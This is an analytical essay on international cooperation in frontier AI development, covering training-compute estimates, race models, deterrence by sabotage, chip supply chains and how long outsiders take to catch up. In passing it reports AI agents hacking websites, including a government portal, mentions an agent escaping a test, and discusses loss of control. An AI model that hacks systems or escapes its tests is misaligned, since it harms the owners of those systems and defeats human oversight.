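# International cooperation on AI development: forms, preconditions and limits

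## What cooperation on AI development means and what it is for

International cooperation on AI development covers the arrangements through which governments and leading AI companies coordinate how the most capable AI systems are built. Some arrangements are modest, such as an agreed phone number to call when a system goes wrong. Others are mostly still proposals, such as treaties under which rival states would cap the size of the systems they train and let inspectors verify compliance.

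*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems companies build on them. A *developer* is a company or public body that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI in the United States or DeepSeek in China.

### How a frontier model comes to exist

A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, which the developer sets through training. The developer feeds text, images and code through the model, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. This takes specialised chips, data centres to house and power them, data, training algorithms, and researchers to improve those algorithms. The think tank Brookings (2021) named data, computing capacity, knowledge and talent as inputs that benefit from scale, and concluded that governments working apart would waste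 money duplicating one another's investments.

Computing is the easiest of these inputs to put a number on. *Training compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. For the main phase of training a language model, engineers estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The six arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training procedure works out the correction. Take an invented but realistic case: 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that nominally does 10¹⁵ operations a second, and manages 40% of that in practice, contributes 4 × 10¹⁴. With 20,000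 such chips the run takes 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days, and the installation draws somewhere near 30 megawatts with its cooling. The formula leaves out the later phases, in which the developer trains the model by trial and reward, so the result is a floor and not a total.

A 30-megawatt data centre is hard to hide from the government on whose territory it stands, because it needs a building, a grid connection and purchased chips. The government may not know what runs inside, however. *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a game-theoretic study by the US research institute RAND about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work), argues that a state that cannot monitor its own AI industry cannot prove to a rival that it is keeping a bargain. This is one reason it recommends registries of computing hardware, licensing, facility audits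 and incident reporting. Monitoring another country's AI industry is harder still. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington wants US intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally, and government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre as a demonstration.

Chips also give governments their strongest leverage, because few firms can make the best ones and a state can forbid their sale abroad. That leverage weakens if the buyer learns to manage without imported chips, which China is trying to do. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a US House committee that China is pursuing every layer of the technology, from chips and compute infrastructure to models and applications.

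Governments have much less control over staff and algorithms. They can count researchers and refuse them visas, but an improvement to a training recipe may fit on a page. Such improvements let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a limit in FLOP becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve, even if nobody cheats. Knowledge and techniques also spread from the leading developers to those behind them through published papers, people changing jobs or theft, a process called *diffusion*. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that controls on dangerous capabilities can weaken while policy stays unchanged, and that export controls delay the spread of these capabilities but may not contain them permanently. Because his economic framework is stylised, it shows how controls could erode but not how fast they do.

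An *open-weight model* speeds up diffusion considerably because its developer publishes the trained parameters. Anyone with the hardware can then run or modify the model, and no government can recall the parameters once they are released. The two leading AI powers may not want fewer such models. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) describes China as seeking influence by spreading its technology abroad, and recommends that the United States respond by increasing support for its own open models.

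*Automated AI R&D* means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems. It would change the list of inputs, because a developer whose models do the work of its staff can turn computing power directly into research. New recipes would then come faster and with fewer outward signs, such as hiring. Much of the worry that an agreement could not keep up with the technology stems from this possibility.

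### Four forms of cooperation

The main forms of cooperation, from least to most binding, are exchanging information, agreeing on common standards and tests, accepting coordinated limits, and running joint institutions or projects.

Exchanging information leaves each party free to build what it likes. For example, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up an *incident channel*, a standing line by which governments warn each other of serious AI incidents. Countries can also share safety research, test results and opinions. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, describes several years of unofficial meetings at which Chinese and American experts discussed the meaning of terms, loss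 of control, cyber threats, biological risks and measures for building confidence.

A common standard requires more, since a developer may have to change how it works to meet it. The main example is the international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in 2024. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) lists standard-setting among the functions of these state-backed technical bodies. The network is meant to make their results comparable. If two institutes test the same model by different measures, they may reach different conclusions, and the developer can then quote the more favourable one. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, saw a need for consistent metrics and criteria for judging risk, and for institutes to share expertise, datasets and infrastructure. Such a network depends on its members' priorities remaining stable. A column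 in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন*, observes that under Trump the American institute has moved from safety towards national security and strategic competition.

A *coordinated limit* is a restriction on AI development that several parties accept on condition that the others accept it too. The model is arms control. In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres because the other did. A coordinated limit on AI might cap the compute used to train any one model, or commit the parties to *pacing*, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is technically possible, up to and including a pause. Either would need *verification*, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping the agreement without having to trust their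 word. As of late November 2026, the United States and China had no such limit on development. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit closed without any formal AI agreement. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Joint institutions pool the work itself. Advocates usually point to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and propose a "CERN for AI". RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found that the name covers five distinct concepts, with no consistent opinion on form, function or purpose. In mid-2026, China announced the World AI Cooperation Organization with 38 countries. Its aims, according to Prothom Alo, include making it easier for developing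 countries to use AI, and it will invest in infrastructure and transfer technology. That is quite different from rivals building a frontier model together. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) doubt that centralising helps. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, they argue that only networked and distributed governance can respond to the pace of AI.

The ranking is rough. A joint laboratory that two governments fund and can leave at will binds them less than a cap with inspections does. It belongs at the top only in the full version, in which the members give up their separate frontier projects. Finer divisions are also possible. Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts proposals into seven models:

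- scientific consensus-building
- political consensus-building and norm-setting
- coordination of policy and regulation
- enforcement of standards or restrictions
- stabilisation and emergency response
- international joint research
- distribution of benefits or access

Most of these fit fairly easily into the four forms. Emergency response is largely a matter of sharing information quickly. Distribution of benefits is the exception, because it concerns who gets to use AI rather than how it is built.

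### Which risks call for which form

RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) argues that neither the United States nor China can manage the misuse of AGI alone, citing rogue actors developing weapons of mass destruction, autonomous agents triggering crises, and disruptions that cascade beyond a state's capacity to respond. It adds that both countries want to avoid miscalculations that could lead to an unwanted war. The reasons a country cannot handle these dangers alone differ from one danger to another, and they largely determine which form of cooperation would help.

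Escalation through misunderstanding is the simplest case. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks online autonomously, and in 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its own agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, finds it unclear how the American and Chinese governments would assure each other that no deliberate attack was under way if agents hacked into sensitive infrastructure in either country. If the intrusion is an accident, neither side gains from the confusion, so sharing information can do much to clear it up. A communication channel for this purpose is cheap and needs no inspectors. But a government that had attacked deliberately would also call it an accident, so the claim is credible only with supporting evidence.

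When an AI accident can spread across borders, the main problem is warning other countries in time. If banks or power companies in a dozen countries have built the same faulty model into their systems, the country where the fault first appears can warn the rest, but only if they have all agreed beforehand what to report. It is not clear that the US-China channel rests on such an agreement. Stephen Wu, an investor, told AFP that the real questions were whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end. Without a definition, a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash might all qualify, or none might. A warning system for accidents therefore needs some common standards before its information is much use.

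One country's strict rules do little to protect it from misuse of AI, because someone who wants help making a biological weapon will look for the capable model with the poorest safeguards, wherever its developer is based. A warning after the fact comes too late. It would help if every developer of sufficiently capable models met a minimum standard for safeguards, with tests that other countries accept. Open-weight models have to be tested before release, because a later user can strip the safeguards out. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Standard's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would share information but would not establish a common test.

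Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and people can no longer correct or stop it, is harder to match to a single form of cooperation. Knowledge is part of the remedy, and rivals can share some of it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety research can advance dangerous capabilities or expose sensitive information, and identifies verification mechanisms and shared protocols as areas that may be suitable. But knowledge does not remove the incentive to race. A state that fears falling behind may take a risk it understands, and its caution may depend on the caution of its rivals. This is the main argument for coordinated limits. A joint project would address the same incentive by turning competitors into partners, but they would have to share control over the result.

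### Cooperation on the use or trade of AI

Much of what governments announce as AI cooperation concerns the use of AI rather than its development. In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Both agreements cover only military use and place no limits on what developers train. Cooperation on shared civilian uses is easier still. Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a Cambridge policy paper that draws on 714 documents from international organisations, recommends starting in specific domains through existing frameworks while states keep their autonomy in sensitive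 areas.

Trade is a third subject. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes the American AI Export Program, which offers partner countries financing, a place for their leading AI companies alongside American suppliers, and volunteers to help put AI into public services. The program's aim is to sell and spread American technology. But trade overlaps with development at one point, the sale of chips, because an agreement about who may buy advanced processors also helps determine who can train a frontier model.

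Some governments and analysts think binding cooperation on AI development is unnecessary or harmful. Trump said at the September 2026 summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) rejects arms control for AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, without trying to restrict the pace of progress.

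## Deciding whether an agreement is needed

An agreement is worth making only if the parties, acting separately, would take risks that none of them would choose if they decided together. Sensible people can end up in that position. Precautions delay only the developer or state that takes them, while much of the harm from an accident falls on others. If being first also brings large rewards, each party may cut its precautions because it expects the others to cut theirs.

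### A race in numbers

Suppose two parties each choose whether to be careful or to race for a prize worth 10. They split the prize equally if they make the same choice, and a lone racer takes all of it. The probability of a catastrophe is zero if both are careful, 10% if one races and 15% if both do. A catastrophe reduces each party's payoff by D. A lone racer therefore expects 10 − 0.1D, the careful party expects −0.1D, and two racers expect 5 − 0.15D each. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a general pattern.

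| Cost of catastrophe | Both careful | Racing alone | Careful while the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 20 | 5 | 8 | −2 | 2 |
| D = 80 | 5 | 2 | −8 | −7 |
| D = 120 | 5 | −2 | −12 | −13 |

With D = 20, each party does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 8 rather than 5 if the other is careful, and 2 rather than −2 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. A promise alone doesn't solve it, because each party gains 3 by breaking the promise if the other keeps it. The agreement has to change the payoffs so that a party racing alone expects to lose more than 3 from being caught. If inspectors would catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 6.

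With D = 80, each party does best by doing what the other does. Against a careful partner, care yields 5 and racing yields 2. Against a racer, care yields −8 and racing yields −7. This is an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt. Neither party gains by racing against a careful partner, so each would race only out of fear that the other will. An agreement therefore has to give each party enough confidence that the other will be careful. The confidence needed is low, because care is the better choice once a party thinks the other is more than 25% likely to be careful. The general threshold is 100/D − 1, so at D = 60 it rises to two thirds.

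With D = 120, each party does best by taking care whatever the other does, so no agreement is needed. The parties might still want to exchange evidence, because each acts on its own estimate of D. If one estimates D at 20 and the other at 120, the first races and the second takes care, so the second, which fears catastrophe more, gets no prize and faces a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the second party instead estimates D at 80, it races too.

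The boundaries between the three games lie at D = 50 and D = 100, but they depend heavily on how much the winner takes. If a lone racer got 7 and left 3 for the other, the boundaries would fall to 20 and 40. Disagreement over whether AI rivals face a prisoner's dilemma is therefore partly about danger and partly about how much coming first is worth.

### What the race models assume

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies this kind of table to AI companies. It lists five factors that make cooperation easier: confidence that the other side will cooperate, a larger gain when both sides are careful, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from racing alone, and a larger loss when everyone races. Liability law and regulation change these factors. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think this is the most plausible reason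 why drug companies, which also want to reach the market early, do not sacrifice the safety of their products.

Any change that resolves a prisoner's dilemma would also resolve a stag hunt, but the reverse is not true. A government unsure which of the two it faces can play it safe by designing an agreement for the prisoner's dilemma, but it will then ask for inspections that may be unnecessary and that its rival may refuse.

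Their analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage in being first, which they concede may not exist, since later entrants have done better in many markets. They also model only a single round of play, which makes the outlook overly pessimistic, because companies that deal with one another repeatedly can reward care and punish haste. Very rapid progress would weaken these incentives, since one breakthrough might settle the contest and leave no later rounds.

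*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds the number of competitors and what they know about each other to the analysis. In its model, each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score always wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster. *Enmity* ranges from 0, where a team does not care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

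Setting μ at 2 and enmity at 1 in their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams increase the danger here because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by being reckless. But when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams are reckless and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. Lower enmity always reduces the danger. Halving it lowers the 60% in the table to 20%.

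Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about capabilities can be dangerous, because a team that can see a rival just behind it has a strong reason to drop its precautions. This is a problem for proposals to calm a race through openness. But the result depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, a paper that the Journal of Conflict Resolution published in 2024, replaced that rule with a lottery. Two states compete, and the chance that state i wins is

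P(i wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

where k is capability minus safety and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. With m = 6, a lead of 0.1 in k wins 65% of the time. With m = 20 it wins 88% of the time, and as m grows without limit the model turns back into the older one. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a small sacrifice of safety then buys a large improvement in the odds. They also found that openness works in two directions. Some states discover that they are far apart and relax, while others discover that they are close and cut corners. In their main simulation, public knowledge of capabilities was the more dangerous condition only when m exceeded about 6. Below that, keeping capabilities private was worse.

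Whether states should share or hide their capabilities therefore depends on the stage of the technology. Early on, when nobody knows which research will pay off, publishing what each side can do should reduce risk. Near the end of a race between close rivals, publishing may increase risk. The paper's example of close rivals is the space race, in which the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 led Washington to revive a delayed satellite programme. Such cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they do not test it. The model also fixes each state's capability and budget in advance and leaves out the possibility of a deal, so it can show when a race is dangerous but not whether negotiators could end it.

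### Whether there is a race, and whether it is worth stopping

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) deny that states are racing at all. In mid-2025 they saw little government investment in frontier systems, researchers still moving between leading laboratories and countries, and many frontier models with open weights, none of which they would expect in a real race. They cite work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found nothing in public rhetoric or visible investment to support the claim that China was racing to AGI. They worry that a government that declares a race gives its rival a reason to start one.

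Boasts have led to an arms race before. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States responded by building its own quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. In terms of the payoff table, the boast lowered American confidence in Soviet restraint, which in an assurance game is enough to start a race that nobody wants.

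If this is the situation with AI, the remedy is easy: less talk of winning and better evidence about what the other side is doing. I would not rely on this too heavily, though. The signs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list could change within a year. Companies can also race when governments do not, and Askell and colleagues' argument requires only competition between companies. Evidence may not settle the matter either. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that one side's reasonable hedging looks like aggression to the other, and that diplomatic communication cannot entirely remove such misreadings.

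Other people accept that there is a race and see no reason to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which rejects this position, describes its supporters as opposing all mandatory testing of models because it would slow innovation and let China win. It says they also believe that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also reject the position, give further arguments for speed. If AI will cure diseases and raise incomes, each year of delay harms people who would have benefited. Researchers may also be able to learn how to control very capable systems only if they have such systems to study and to help with the research.

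This disagreement doesn't appear in the payoff table because joint care doesn't lower anyone's payoff there. If care instead delays the benefits and lowers each party's payoff by c, joint care is worth 5 − c and joint racing is worth 5 − 0.15D, so an agreement benefits the parties only if c is below 0.15D. With D = 20, c must be below 3. Someone who thinks the delay would lower payoffs by more than that should oppose the agreement even if it could be perfectly enforced.

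Delay does not automatically reduce danger. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one. A slower developer reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spends longer there, so slowing down reduces the total danger only if the first effect is larger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing leaves less safety work done by the time each level arrives, because competitors put their people and their AI systems into getting ahead. This is a good argument against a headlong race, but it does not establish how much slower would be best, and nobody has measured c or D.

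### Slowing down alone

A party that wants more caution could be more cautious itself, without an agreement. In the payoff table, this should work when D = 80. If one party visibly commits itself to care, the other gets 5 for care and 2 for racing, so it should follow. If it races anyway, the careful party gets −8, only 1 less than the −7 it would have got by racing too. When D = 20, the same commitment lets the other party get 8 by racing.

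Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely partly on this kind of influence. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, mutual racing 2, racing alone 4 and being left behind 0. They lower mutual racing to 1, because of the catastrophic risks, and racing alone to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but racing still never leaves a state worse off than restraint would, and it leaves the state better off (1 against 0) if the rival races. Their argument therefore depends on their further claim that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

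A leader has somewhat more room to slow down than its head start suggests. In Gan's model, a follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion from the leader, which declines as the gap closes. A follower six months behind, which initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader, takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Both durations are assumptions Gan took from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the example illustrates the mechanism and does not estimate how long any real country has.

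A leader can slow down alone only so far. If it moves more slowly than the follower's own research, it will be overtaken unless it finishes first. Gan also found that some domestic rules could lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe while raising the overall risk of one. Rules that slowed the leader late in the process did this, because the follower could then catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. Slowing down alone is therefore most attractive to a party that can do it early or that expects to be copied.

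### Keeping a lead and spending it on safety

Others propose gaining time for caution by getting far ahead. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this some support. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1, a team ahead by 0.2 has only a 20% chance of avoiding disaster, while a team ahead by 1 can take full precautions.

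In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, head of the US developer Anthropic, argues that democracies should form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and denies them to adversaries. He expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, and compares a country facing a rival three years ahead to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Members would coordinate their safety rules, and countries willing to meet the coalition's standards could join, ideally until it included the whole world. Within the US, he wants independent testing of powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

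Amodei's plan relies on rules for caution and on the lead to make those rules practical. He does not propose using the lead to slow down. It is uncertain whether a leader would use its advantage to make room for such rules, and there is at least one discouraging precedent. Emery-Xu and colleagues, drawing on Daniel Ellsberg, note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it had become clear that Germany would lose the war.

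The rival's behaviour is the larger difficulty. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technology races, finds that a state which is behind will wait to use a dangerous technology until it catches up, if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues report from the same line of work that a wide gap lowers risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high. In an extension of their own model, where the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both sides take less care. A large lead therefore works best against a rival that does not much mind losing, but a coalition that withholds chips and penalises states for staying outside seems likely to face a rival that minds a great deal.

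A lead is also hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3, while only level 5 would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. A rival that steals the leader's model closes the gap if it has the skill to use it. A rival can also train its own system on the answers the leader's model gives to paying customers.

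A leader could instead use its advantage to bargain for an agreement, by offering to share part of it. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, although the size of the gap between the two states also matters when the rewards of pre-eminence are high.

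### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals will restrain each other without a treaty. A state on course for *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, threatens other states whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. Those states will therefore try to stop it, first by spying, then by secretly corrupting its training runs, then by open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort with missiles. Knowing this, no state will try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argue that the leading AI powers are already in it.

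The threat of sabotage is attractive because it needs little trust. In the payoff table with D = 20, suppose that sabotage succeeds with probability q, and that success leaves the lone racer with no prize and removes the risk of catastrophe. The racer then expects 8(1 − q), so care becomes the better choice once q exceeds three eighths. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that building underground would be a poor defence, because construction could take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre and the project would still be open to hackers and insiders.

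But according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence is stable only if each side has enough insight into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect both conditions to weaken. Developers will improve their security, partly with the help of AI, and if hacking and covert sabotage stop working, governments will have only missiles left. A government might then risk nuclear war by striking a data centre where it wrongly believed a dangerous training run was under way. Better algorithms and chips will also eventually let developers work without large data centres, which will leave fewer targets to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence might slow AI for a while but is unlikely to halt it permanently.

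Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by asking the powers to state which acts would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, accept inspections that separate threatening projects from ordinary AI services, and reach formal understandings not to fortify their sites. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium as ineffective because nobody could verify it, but inspections raise the same problem. Inspections and understandings about fortification also have to be negotiated, so a government that relied on sabotage would still need its rival to agree on what inspectors may see and which projects count as a threat.

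## Working out which countries and firms must take part

A coalition is broad enough when the countries and firms outside it cannot stop it from achieving its purpose. How much they can hinder it depends on the form of cooperation.

Two countries are enough for incident warnings to be useful. If one government tells another that an AI agent has escaped from a test, the warning is just as useful if a third country hasn't joined. Two countries can also test models jointly. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI. K3 was far behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks but did not refuse to help with them, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026). Tests like these do not require Chinese participation because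 K3 is an open-weight model.

A common standard for safeguards needs more participants. The two institutes could report that K3's safeguards did not work, but they could not make Moonshot improve them. A standard that only some developers adopt still has some value, because each developer that joins leaves attackers fewer models to choose from.

A single outsider can make a coordinated limit fail altogether. If the members stop short of a capability they consider too dangerous and an outsider then reaches it, the members have held back their own development and still face the danger. Anyone judging a proposed limit therefore has to ask who could reach that capability, and how soon.

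### Where the developers, computing power and chips are

The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data up to December 2025, American developers had built every model at the top of the index since 2023. Epoch lists one of these developers, Google DeepMind, under both the United States and the United Kingdom. China comes second, with developers such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives Stanford University's count of leading models as 50 American and 30 Chinese. Other countries are much further behind. The French developer Mistral released a model in May 2025 that scored about 135 on Epoch's index, when OpenAI's o3 had already scored about 147.

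Computing power is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10% to China and 18% to everyone else. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median implies a Chinese total of around 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 12% of the 17.1 million worldwide in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which is roughly consistent with Epoch's 10%.

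Who owns the compute matters as well as where it is. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of them rent much of it out. Epoch AI also found that most AI compute probably does not go to the top frontier developers. A limit on those developers alone would therefore leave much of the hardware available to a newcomer, so the companies that own the data centres would have to take part too.

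Much of the chip supply chain lies outside both of the leading AI powers:

| Stage | Main companies | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon, and high-bandwidth memory feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it from sitting idle. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

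China is building its own supply chain, but Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. In Epoch's analysis of the memory bottleneck, Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte, so it would produce about a hundred times as much compute. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

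These production figures understate what Chinese developers can use. IFP, which favours a larger American lead, estimates that the US has 50 to 100 times China's chip production but only about 10 times its access to compute. It attributes the difference to approved sales, smuggling, foundries that make chips for Chinese front companies, and cloud services. The White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. A country with no frontier developer can therefore still matter to a limit, because it can host a foreign developer's training run.

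### How far behind the followers are

Epoch found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in 2026. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Epoch estimated a gap of six to seven months for a newer pair of models. The article said the gap could widen to nine months, partly because the US had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers had made *distillation*, or training a model on a stronger one's answers, harder.

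Other measures make the lead look very small. In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* said K3 had nearly erased the lead, citing a test of front-end coding. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. That figure compares DeepSeek's 81.1 with Anthropic's 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark. Scores bunch together near the top of such a scale, which has a maximum of 100. DeepSeek missed 18.9 points and Anthropic 16.6, so DeepSeek's shortfall was about 14% larger. A 3% gap in scores is compatible with a gap of seven months, but only the gap in months indicates how long the United States could wait.

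An American limit without China could last roughly as long as the American lead, which is the time Chinese developers would need to reach the level at which the Americans had stopped. It could last somewhat longer if, as in Gan's model, the follower depends partly on copying the leader. Amodei accepts that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI, takes Amodei's passage on this as its starting point. Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks the obstacle is more psychological than technical, because each new sign of Chinese progress in some other area revives the fear of losing. If so, extending the lead will not settle whether China has to be included.

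Open-weight models complicate this because the outsider may be anyone with enough hardware to run them. Epoch AI found that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed the previous November. The lag may be longer than four months. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI found that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so it would take nearly seven months to advance 8 points. With either lag, a limit that let developers keep publishing model weights would do little to hold back countries that had not signed.

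### How long an outsider takes to catch up

Suppose the members of an agreement train no model with more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the strongest outsider can use only 10²⁵, a fiftieth as much. These amounts are realistic. In estimates it labels speculative, Epoch puts Grok 4, which the US developer xAI released in July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released that September, at 1.5 × 10²⁵.

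The outsider can catch up without buying any chips. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor g each year, the outsider reaches the level at which the members stopped after

t = ln(50) / ln(g) years

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The outsider needs about 3.6 years if g is 3, about 2.2 years if g is 6, and a little under one year if g is 60.

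An outsider can take less time to reach a fixed level of capability than to catch up with the members, who can also use better algorithms. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that AI continues to improve under a cap on training compute. If everyone gets the same gains, the members keep their original lead. The outsider therefore defeats an agreement meant to prevent anyone from having a model of a certain capability, but does much less harm to one meant only to prevent the members from being overtaken. An agreement of the first kind also has to lower its cap as algorithms improve, or the members will reach the dangerous level themselves.

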